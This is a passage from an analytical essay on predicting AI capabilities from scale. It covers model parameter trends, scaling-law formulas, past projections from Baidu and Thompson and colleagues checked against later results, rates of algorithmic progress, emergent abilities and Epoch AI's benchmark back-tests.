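| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Developer |

The models of 2024 were smaller than GPT-4 but performed better. Erdil noted that Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the original GPT-4 on an index of many benchmarks. The Chinchilla correction partly explains this, because it shifted training compute from larger models to more text. After ChatGPT, companies also had so many users that the cost of running a model mattered as much as the cost of training it, which made it economical to train a small model on more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends. Developers had also begun to train small models to imitate large ones, a method called distillation. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering gave developers another reason to keep models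 small, since a smaller model produces those chains faster and more cheaply.

Erdil expected the decline to end, giving an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether he was right, because Li's interval for GPT-5 runs from a third of GPT-4's estimated size to more than three times it. The return to larger models is easier to see among Chinese developers. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi had all released trillion-parameter models by June 2026. It also reports outside estimates that put Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in the trillions.

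Between 2023 and 2024, model size fell while benchmark scores rose, so no curve in which scores rise with parameter count can fit both years.

### The best size for a fixed amount of text

The 20-to-1 rule assumes that developers can always find more text. Compute has been growing much faster than the supply of good text, so developers increasingly have to train on the same text in several passes, called epochs. Too many epochs make a model overfit, meaning it learns quirks of its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

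*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studied models trained on datasets of 200 million tokens. With standard settings, adding parameters or epochs eventually made the models worse. When the researchers tuned the settings that limit overfitting (regularisation) for each model size, loss kept falling as a power law in the parameter count.

In November 2026, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, extended this to a general formula. With U for the number of distinct tokens, R for the number of epochs and M for the number of models in an ensemble, it is

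L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ − [F/(N^ν U^ε R^ρ)] (1 − 1/M)^μ

The first three terms are Chinchilla's, with repeated tokens counted each time they appear. The fourth is a penalty for overfitting, which is zero for a single epoch, grows with more epochs or a larger model, and shrinks with more distinct text. The last is the gain from averaging the predictions of several models, or of several saved versions of one model. It is zero when only one model or version is used.

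They found that the best model size for a fixed dataset keeps growing with compute, provided that developers strengthen weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training. For 5 trillion tokens, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 250 billion parameters. At 10^29 FLOP, their formula gives nearly 7,000 times as many, counted across all the models in the ensemble.

Three ways of spending 10^29 FLOP, a budget within Finnveden's more-likely-than-not range, show how unsettled the "right" size is:

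| Basis | Parameters | Distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Finnveden's equations | 250 trillion | 67 trillion |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 29 trillion | 580 trillion |
| Vegesna, Baron and colleagues | About 1,700 trillion | 5 trillion |

The last row is a very long extrapolation. Vegesna and colleagues report that their recommended settings stay close to the best at 16 times the compute they fitted, but some of those fits used only 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the dataset in the table. The figure also adds up the parameters of an ensemble of networks, which is yet another way to define size. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) finds that an ensemble can beat one wider or deeper model with the same budget of parameters and tokens.

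### Compute, loss and what size still predicts

Training compute is a better measure of scale than parameter count for most purposes, because it reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. It also held up better after the Chinchilla correction. But compute alone doesn't distinguish Gopher from Chinchilla, which used the same amount and scored 7.6 points apart on MMLU. A trend in compute is reliable only while developers keep dividing it between model size and training text in a similar way. The usual formula for training compute also omits compute spent generating synthetic training text, which Erdil thought was becoming more important.

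Loss does separate Chinchilla from Gopher, which supports Finnveden's choice. But the formula puts them only 0.03 nats apart, while their scores on the three tests differ by 8 to 11 points, so a small error in the loss can mean a large error in the predicted score. When models divide text into tokens differently, researchers compare their losses per byte of the same text. By that measure, Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of The Pile, a large and varied collection of text, though Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla might have seen more of it during training.

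Size remains useful for predicting how many facts a model stores. Nobody can work out the founding year of an obscure museum by reasoning, so a model has to store it. Storing one year out of 500 possible years takes about nine bits, and experiments that Li cites suggest that a model can store roughly 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Among open-weight models, parameter count explained 90% of the variation in scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It explained 71% on MMLU and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which newer models do much better than older models of the same size.

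The SimpleQA result is based on ten models. Li's own questions gave 91% across 93 models, but he had removed questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong, which itself creates some of the correlation. Recall also depends on training. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Chinchilla answered 31.5% correctly from memory after seeing five examples, while Gopher, which has four times as many parameters, answered 24.5% correctly.

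## Can training methods be treated as fixed?

The second premise is that training methods stay fixed. Two projections from 2019 and 2020 relied on it, and later results allow at least a partial check of both.

### Baidu's projection for five tasks

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, set improvements in network design aside because they found them too hard to predict. They asked how much more data, and how many more parameters, the networks of the day would need to go beyond human accuracy. They used two power laws:

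error = α × m^β_g

parameters = σ × m^β_p

Here m is the amount of training data, counted in words, characters or images. The exponent β_g is negative, so error falls as data grows. The exponent β_p is between 0.5 and 1, so the model has to grow with the data, but more slowly.

The constants came from earlier experiments at Baidu. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained some of the best networks of the time on subsets of a dataset, each about twice the size of the last. For each subset, they searched for the model size that performed best. Error followed a power law in every domain, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. Theory had suggested −0.5 or −1, so error fell much more slowly with extra data than theorists expected.

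The projection depends only on ratios. For word prediction, the error had to fall from 3.37 to 2.48 nats per word, a factor of 1.36. With β_g at −0.066, the data had to grow by a factor of 1.36^(1/0.066), or about 100. With β_p at 0.68, the model had to grow by a factor of 100^0.68, or 23.

| Task | Error then | Target | Growth in data | Growth in model | Projected parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
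| Predicting words | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | 100× | 23× | 23.8 billion |
| Predicting characters | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | 971× | 456× | 146 billion |
| Translation | 28% of word pieces | 12% | 750× | 90× | 18.9 billion |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% of characters | 4% | 33× | 6.6× | 727 million |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | 19.4% of images | 5% | 81× | 12× | 732 million |

(For speech, the printed constants give about 20 times the data, not 33.)

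The targets, which were beyond human level, came from experts' wishes and from estimates of the lowest possible error. The two text targets are close to Claude Shannon's 1951 lower bounds on the unpredictability of English. The source cited for the image target is the paper on the ImageNet challenge, in which a trained annotator had a 5.1% error rate with five guesses per image. The projection allowed the model only one guess.

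All the models except the image classifier were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary of what they have read. One pass through the projected data on a single chip would have taken 84 days for images and about 9,600 years for characters. For word prediction, the team worked out how a more efficient network on 2,048 chips could finish a pass in about a week.

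### How the five targets fared

Models soon reached the projected sizes. By mid-2020, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was larger than all five. It's harder to tell whether anyone met the targets, because researchers mostly moved on to other datasets and measures.

ImageNet allows the best comparison. In 2022 Google's CoCa, with 2.1 billion parameters, got 9.0% of the images wrong. The Baidu formulas give about 250 million parameters for that error, but CoCa's developers weren't trying to keep it small. In 2023 EVA-02, with 304 million parameters, got 10.0% wrong. The formulas give about 200 million for that error, so the projected size was roughly right. But EVA-02 also learned from another model that had trained on about two billion images, far more than the 11 million the formulas give. Even a classifier that identified every image correctly might miss the 5% target. Northcutt, Athalye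 and Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels on the ImageNet test images are wrong.

The speech target of 4% errors per character applied to Baidu's own collection of 11,940 hours of recordings. On LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings, Google's Conformer got 1.9% of words wrong on the clean recordings and 3.9% on the harder ones in 2020. Errors per character are normally lower than errors per word, so both results are better than 4%. The model had 119 million parameters, a sixth of the projected size. But people reading books aloud are easier to transcribe than most speakers.

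For characters, DeepMind researchers reported in 2023 that Chinchilla could compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3% of their original size, not counting the size of the model. That is 0.66 bits per byte, slightly better than the target, and Chinchilla was half the projected size. But the Baidu team had used news text, whereas Wikipedia files contain a lot of repetitive markup, and Chinchilla had probably seen many of the articles in training.

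No model has yet been shown to reach the word target of 2.48 nats per word. The Baidu experiments used the Billion Word dataset with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. In 2019, Transformer-XL, with 0.8 billion parameters, reached 3.08 nats on the full vocabulary, which is a harder test. Brown and colleagues then left the dataset out of GPT-3's tests because so much of it was in the training text. GPT-3 reached 3.02 nats per word on the Penn Treebank, another collection of news, without any training on it. That result was well short of the target, although GPT-3 was seven times the projected size.

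Nobody can check whether the translation target was met, because translation researchers report BLEU and similar measures rather than the share of word pieces a network predicts wrongly.

These results are too mixed to show whether the projected sizes were too high or too low overall. They also provide little evidence about recurrent networks, which four of the five projections were based on, because developers switched to Transformers before anyone trained recurrent networks at the projected sizes.

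### A forecast of prohibitive bills

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues extrapolated from compute instead of data. They reviewed 1,058 papers on five benchmarks and fitted curves of error against the computing power used for each result.

Theory suggests that the compute needed should rise steeply as error falls. In a very flexible network, the number of parameters has to grow with the number of training examples. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows as the square of the data. Error falls at best as one over the square root of the data, so halving it takes at least four times the data and 16 times the compute. In general, compute grows at least as the fourth power of the factor by which error is reduced.

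The actual results were much worse. On ImageNet, compute measured as the number of operations in one pass through the network grew as about the ninth power of performance (95% interval 7 to 13.9). Training compute, estimated from the hardware and running time, grew as about the 14th power, so halving the error would take about 16,000 times as much compute.

They extended two curves, one polynomial and one exponential, which fitted the existing results about equally well. For the nearer of their targets, the bills were:

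| Benchmark | Error then | Target | Compute, polynomial (FLOP) | Cost, polynomial | Cost, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (images) | 11.5% | 5% | 10^28 | $10^11 | $10^19 |
| MS COCO (finding objects) | 46.7% | 30% | 10^32 | $10^15 | $10^21 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (questions on a passage) | 4.6% | 2% | 10^24 | $10^7 | $10^15 |
| CoNLL 2003 (finding names) | 6.5% | 2% | 10^52 | $10^35 | $10^74 |
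| WMT 2014 (English to French) | 54.4% | 30% | 10^32 | $10^15 | $10^22 |

Even on the cheaper curve, reaching 5% error on ImageNet would cost $100 billion and emit ten billion pounds of carbon dioxide. Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay this. They concluded that deep learning would either become dramatically more efficient or stall, and offered the figures as a measure of how much efficiency it needed to gain. Their projections leave out improvements in algorithms, although they had estimated that three years of such improvements on ImageNet were equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute.

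CoCa is a fair test of the ImageNet curve. Interpolating between the polynomial figures for 11.5% and 5% error gives a projection of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and $30 million for CoCa's 9.0% error. CoCa trained for about five days on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, which could have performed at most 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. That is about a twelfth of the projected computation, though the ratio is rough because the published figures are rounded to powers of ten.

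The projection for MS COCO was off by far more. In 2023 Co-DETR, built on an image network with 304 million parameters, reduced the error to 34%. According to the polynomial curve, reaching that error should have cost about $3 trillion and taken nearly a million times GPT-3's training compute. Earlier researchers had used far more compute on this benchmark for small improvements, which implied that the compute needed rises with roughly the 50th power of 1/error. At that power, every 10% cut in the error multiplies the projected compute by about 200.

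The translation target was never realistic. The error is 100 minus the BLEU score, so a 30% error means a BLEU score of 70, but Finnveden had put the maximum at 55.

Developers also turned out to be willing to spend much more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

### How fast methods improve

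Researchers usually measure improvements in training methods by the compute they save. If a new method matches an old one with a tenth of the training compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. A widely used 2024 estimate is that language model training became about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023, with the gain doubling every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, also from a 2024 study.

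Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a similar answer in a different way. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The slope k describes how much capability improves with extra compute, and b describes the quality of the training methods. Estimates of k averaged 0.168 and came from comparing models of different sizes within the same Llama family, since Meta had trained each family with the same methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

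The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50 times a year, mostly because the three Llama families gave different slopes. On the central estimate, capability would have risen by 0.3 units a year with no increase in compute. It actually rose by 0.55 units a year, so better methods would account for about half of the rise.

Rates like these change a projection quickly. If compute efficiency doubles every eight months, a task that needed 1,000 times GPT-3's compute in 2020 would need only GPT-3's compute within seven years. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, that would take under four years. Finnveden had guessed that methods might become 10 to 100 times more efficient in five years, whereas doubling every eight months would make them about 180 times more efficient.

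However, a steady yearly rate may be the wrong way to describe the gains. Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that two different recurrent designs improved with data at almost exactly the same rate, and that a better optimiser lowered the error by about 5% without making it fall faster as data increased. If all improvements worked like this, a forecaster could correct a projection that assumes fixed methods by applying the same factor at every scale.

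Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks, grew with scale. They trained both kinds of model with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Other changes, such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order, mostly reduced compute by less than a factor of two each, and these reductions did not grow with scale.

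Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012:

| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to Transformers | 352× |
| The Chinchilla correction | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |

This is about a seventh of the 22,000-fold estimate. At small scale, they found a gain of less than 100-fold. They got their largest figure by extending a trend from tiny models across several orders of magnitude, the same kind of step that makes size projections risky. That figure also depends on how well they tuned the LSTMs. They left out methods introduced after 2023.

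Steeper curves greatly change a projection like Baidu's. Kaplan and colleagues measured a data exponent of 0.095 for Transformers. With that exponent, the improvement in word prediction would take about 25 times the data instead of 100, although the two teams used different text. Gains that grow with scale are also hard to notice from small models alone. Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where a mixture-of-experts design might save only 10% at 10^20 FLOP but be worth four times the compute at 10^25.

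### Gains after pretraining

Loss curves describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, and since late 2024 many models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These steps can raise test scores a lot without changing the pretraining loss, so a projection of scores from loss, like Finnveden's, misses these gains.

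How much post-training adds depends on the test. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for thousands of open-weight models and estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pretraining compute. Models that had only been pretrained were already close to that percentile on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below it on hard mathematics problems and on following instructions.

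The same work offers some support for holding methods fixed. Zhang and colleagues fitted the line to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models above the line was within two percentage points of what they expected. The line for mathematics kept moving up. But three of their four periods lasted only three months, so the test mostly shows that methods can look fixed for three to six months.

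The switch to reasoning models was a larger break. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it made answers much more expensive to produce. Ho and colleagues extended the capability trend as it stood in September 2024, a date they chose because it would make their forecast look worst, and found that it slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. Every model that set a new record after that date was a reasoning model. But in their data, progress roughly doubled in speed from about April 2024, some months before reasoning models appeared, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation for the speedup.

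### Ability per parameter and per dollar

In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), Xiao, Cai and colleagues proposed the "densing law", which concerns model size itself. They trained a family of small reference models and used it to estimate how large a reference model would have to be to match a given model's scores. A model's "capability density" is that size divided by its real size, so a 2-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. They found that the highest density among open models doubled about every 3.3 months, which they later revised to 3.5. At the revised rate, the size needed for a given score falls about elevenfold a year and about a thousandfold in three years.

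Little of this gain in density can be attributed to better methods alone. Density doesn't include training compute, so a developer can raise it just by training a model on more text, as Meta did between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. Distilling a larger model also raises density, but someone has to train the larger model first. The reference models had under a billion parameters, so the equivalent size of any much larger model is an extrapolation. The scores come from public benchmarks, so some of the gain may also come from training material that resembles the tests.

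Small models have nevertheless improved fast. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

Prices have fallen at a similar pace. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 per question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

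Other estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of 10 to 1,000 times a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of 24.5 times on one mathematics benchmark but 3.2 times on a second. Price is an imprecise measure of progress in training methods because it also falls when chips get cheaper or competition reduces profit margins. Roodman and Bye suspect that prices fell steeply at first partly because a premium for new abilities was wearing off.

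### Reading the projection as an upper bound

Defenders of fixed-method projections can argue that the projections are meant to give an upper limit on the model size needed to reach human level, not to predict the size of the first model that gets there. If a model trained with 2020 methods would reach human level at some size, a developer with better methods could reach it at that size or a smaller one, because the old methods would still be available. Zhang and colleagues take a similar view of their own line, which they call conservative because new methods could beat it.

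The argument works well for training compute. CoCa and Co-DETR both used less compute than Thompson and colleagues had projected, and Co-DETR used far less. But such a bound can be too loose to be useful. If efficiency rose 22,000-fold in 11 years, a correct bound from 2012 would have been more than four orders of magnitude too high by 2023.

Treating training methods as fixed works less well for parameter counts, because a better method can call for a larger model. Mixture-of-experts designs, for example, add parameters that need little extra computing power to train. Vegesna and colleagues' formula also gives far larger models once training text runs short. On ImageNet, even the compact EVA-02 was about one and a half times the size the Baidu formulas gave for its error rate.

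The bound also assumes that the original curve is right and that the old method's other inputs are available. If scores would have levelled off below the target under the old methods, the projected size was never enough, and a developer may need a new method to reach the target. Baidu's character model needed 3.4 trillion characters of text as well as 146 billion parameters, so the bound on size would not have helped a developer who could not collect that much text.

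## Can benchmark scores be predicted from scale?

The third premise is that scores follow a known curve and continue to follow it beyond the largest model measured. Researchers have tested this repeatedly since 2022. A good fit usually predicts a model's average score over many tasks to within a few points, provided the model uses no more than about ten times the compute of those already measured. Scores on single tasks are harder to predict, and projections of human-level performance often extend to models with a thousand or more times the compute of those measured.

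### Candidate curves

A straight line and an S-curve both fit the two model scores in the invented example above, but forecasters also use other shapes. One is a power law in the error, where the share of wrong answers falls by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in scale. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a power law to the negative logarithm of the score, which gives a lopsided S-curve.

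In the table, Q is the share of right answers, C is scale, and the other letters are fitted constants. Growth in scale starts from the 100-billion-parameter model.

| Curve | Formula | Score at 10× | Score at 1,000× | Growth needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Q = a + b log C | 70.0% | 90.0% | 1,000× |
| S-curve | Q = 1/(1 + e^(−k(log C − m))) | 69.2% | 83.5% | 26,000× |
| Power law in −ln Q | −ln Q = A/C^α | 68.6% | 81.5% | 150,000× |
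| Power law in the error | 1 − Q = A/C^α | 68.0% | 79.5% | 1,600,000× |

The two power laws miss the smallest model's score of 40% by 1.0 and 2.5 points, which could be noise on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. At ten times the size, the four curves' predictions are within two points of each other, but the model sizes at which the curves reach human level differ by a factor of 1,600.

The straight line continues past 100%, the maximum score. The other curves flatten as they approach it, so going from 90% to 99% takes 5.9 tenfold increases in scale on the S-curve and 10.3 on the power law in the error.

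These three curves also assume that a perfect score is possible. Krajewski and colleagues note that popular benchmarks contain ambiguous and mislabelled questions, and they offer a version of their law with a maximum score below 100%. If the S-curve in the example levels off at 95% instead of 100%, it still fits all three scores to within a quarter of a point, but the model needed to reach 90% is ten times larger.

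A more flexible option comes from Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. Their curve joins several power laws smoothly together. With one join, or "break", it is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error, x is scale and a is the lowest error attainable. Far below the break at d, the bracket is close to 1 and y − a falls with exponent c₀. Far above the break, it falls with exponent c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how sharply the exponent changes. If small models do no better than guessing, c₀ is zero and the curve stays flat until the break. Each further break adds three constants, and with enough of them the formula can fit any smooth curve, even one that falls and then rises, so a close fit to known scores is weak evidence for the formula.

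Caballero and colleagues tested how well the formula predicts held-out results. It beat four simpler formulas on seven of ten BIG-Bench tests in which model size was fixed and training data grew. They also applied it to the GPT-3 models that Finnveden used, fitting it to the seven smaller ones and predicting the scores of GPT-3 itself, which is 13 times larger than the next model down. This worked for the tasks they show. They report that for many other tasks, scores vary so much between training runs that a forecaster would need considerably more than seven model sizes.

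### Predicting loss first

Like Finnveden, many forecasters predict loss first and then convert it into a score, usually with an S-curve. Some replace the general loss with the model's loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. For Llama 3, Meta predicted this loss from compute and then used it to predict accuracy.

The approach depends on loss determining the score, and there is good evidence that it does under controlled conditions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, testing them about every 43 billion tokens. On all 12 benchmarks, models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. The same held for 28 smaller models they trained on different amounts of text. This supports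 Finnveden's crucial assumption, at least for models with the same architecture, training text and tokenizer.

When models are trained on different text, the relationship between their loss and their benchmark scores depends on which text is used to measure loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. When loss was measured on web text, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models. When it was measured on computer code, the order reversed.

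The second step also adds error. Krajewski and colleagues compared both approaches on the same training runs. Scores predicted directly from compute were off by an average of 1.5 points with their power law and 2.0 with a broken power law. Predicting the error on correct answers first, and then the score from that, was off by 4.4 to 4.7 points, because small mistakes in the first prediction grew in the second. However, their models all had the same ratio of text to parameters, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of compute as a measure of scale.

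### Sudden jumps

Any of these curves can fail if scores stay flat as models grow and then rise quickly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of examples. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it.

| Task | First model above chance | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
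|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 family | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 family | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 family | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

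Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one solved example, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 did poorly because it processes text only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which also works from left to right, scored clearly above chance at 540 billion parameters, whereas a curve fitted to the GPT-3 scores would have predicted chance performance at that size.

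Wei and colleagues did not treat these scales as fixed thresholds, since better training text can make an ability appear in a smaller model.

#### All-or-nothing scoring

Some of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, give a simple model of this. Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If the digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. Suppose too that the loss per digit, −ln p, halves with each tenfold increase in size:

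| Parameters | Loss per digit | Each digit right (p) | Whole answer right (p^10) | Average wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.8 | 44.9% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67.0% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 81.9% | 13.5% | 1.8 |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 1.0 |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95.1% | 60.7% | 0.5 |
| 10 trillion | 0.025 | 97.5% | 77.9% | 0.2 |

As models grow from 100 million to 100 billion parameters, loss improves steadily, but the share of answers that are exactly right rises from almost zero to more than a third. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero. Counting wrong digits instead shows that performance improves with size even among the small models.

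The same arithmetic may explain the curve that Krajewski and colleagues use. −ln(p^10) is ten times the loss per digit, so if loss follows a power law, −ln Q does too. They chose the formula because it fitted the data, and they don't propose a mechanism.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on four GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong characters instead of wrong answers. They also disappeared under the original scoring when they used many more questions, because the small models turned out to be right slightly more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only for putting the most probability on the right option.

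A forecaster who can predict p can raise it to the tenth power to predict the exact-answer score, even while current scores are near zero. But small errors in p can produce large errors in the predicted score. If p turns out to be 93% instead of 95%, the score is 48% instead of 60%.

#### Jumps that remain

Du and colleagues found jumps in benchmark scores that remained when they changed the scoring method. On eight of their 12 benchmarks, scores rose smoothly as soon as loss began to fall. On MMLU, C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese) and two sets of mathematical word problems, models of all three sizes stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. When the team rescored the two exams by the probability the model gave to the right option, improvement still began at the same loss.

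Du and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer. The score improved before the turning point, but they argue that it can improve without a model getting better at the task. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25% has a Brier score of 0.75. A model that puts 100% on a random option averages 1.5, which is worse, yet both are right a quarter of the time.

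Chance in training can also produce jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained on addition and tested on longer numbers than those in their training data. Runs that differed only in their random starting point fell into two separate groups, one that performed well and one that performed poorly. The groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on each answer's worst token. With only one run per model size, a forecaster could mistake a lucky run for a jump caused by scale.

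If a jump in performance is sharp enough, no formula fitted to results from below it can predict where it will occur. Caballero and colleagues trained small models on four-digit addition, averaging over 1,000 runs for each amount of training data. Error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only if they had results from 720 examples or more. When they repeated this on simulated data with no noise, they still needed points from about 415 examples, practically at the break.

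### Multiple choice and falling scores

Human-level projections rely heavily on multiple-choice tests, whose scores are also hard to predict because a model's answer depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model doubles the probability of the right option from 10% to 20% but raises the probability of a wrong option from 5% to 25%. The larger model is better at predicting the right answer, but it gets the question wrong where the smaller model got it right.

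In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested how the choice of metric affects predictability, using five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' scores and training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the right answer. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 100%, it was above 0.75 for only about 40% of questions. Scoring answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. Switching to the Brier score did not help much, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that forecasters model how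 those probabilities change with scale.

On some tasks, larger models do worse. In 2023 McKenzie and colleagues published 11 such tasks from a public contest. In one, a model has to end a famous saying with a different word from the usual one, and larger models are more likely to recite the original. Google researchers then tested PaLM, which was trained with about five times the compute of the largest model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with scale on only four of the 11 tasks, while on six it fell and then rose. A straight line, a simple power law and an S-curve can each only rise or only fall, so none of them can describe such a reversal. A forecaster who fitted one of them to scores from the falling part would predict a further fall and miss the later rise.

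### Epoch AI's back-test

Alongside its BIG-Bench forecast, Epoch AI tested how well S-curves predict scores that are already known. It used models from 11 architectures, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. It first used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens. It then converted that loss to "scaled compute", the compute an efficiently trained model would need to reach the same loss. It fitted the curve to the weaker models' scores and checked how well the curve predicted the stronger models' scores.

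Predictions of average scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult selection of BIG-Bench tasks, were off by 6 percentage points one order of magnitude ahead, and by more at greater distances. On the S-curve in the invented example, a six-point rise from 84% to 90% corresponds to a 21-fold difference in model size.

Prediction error varied far more on single tasks. It was below 10% on more than half of them but much higher on some, particularly multiple-choice tasks. The method also needs scores that have already risen somewhat above chance, since scores near chance are little help in predicting a steep rise.

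#### The BIG-Bench forecast

Epoch AI's forecast for BIG-Bench, 80% at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, refers to scaled compute. Developers have since largely stopped reporting results on the full collection, so the nearest check is BIG-Bench Hard, on which they published these scores for models of known compute:

| Model (2024) | Training compute (FLOP) | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 87.5% |
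| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 85.9% |

At face value, the forecast was too pessimistic. Llama 3 70B passed 80% with about a tenth of the predicted compute, and DeepSeek-V3 with about a twentieth. The gap is even wider for Llama 3 70B in scaled compute, because Meta trained it on far more text than is efficient for its size. Its scaled compute is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP under the refitted Chinchilla formula.

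But these models wrote out their reasoning before answering, while earlier BIG-Bench scores mostly came from models that answered directly. In 2022, researchers found that written reasoning raised PaLM's score on BIG-Bench Hard from 52 to 65%. If it raised Llama 3.1 405B's score by the same 13 points, that model would have scored about 73% without it, at a little under two-thirds of the forecast compute, which would be consistent with the forecast. So the S-curve may have been roughly right for models that answered directly, and models may have reached 80% sooner because developers changed how they tested them.

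### Why later studies disagree

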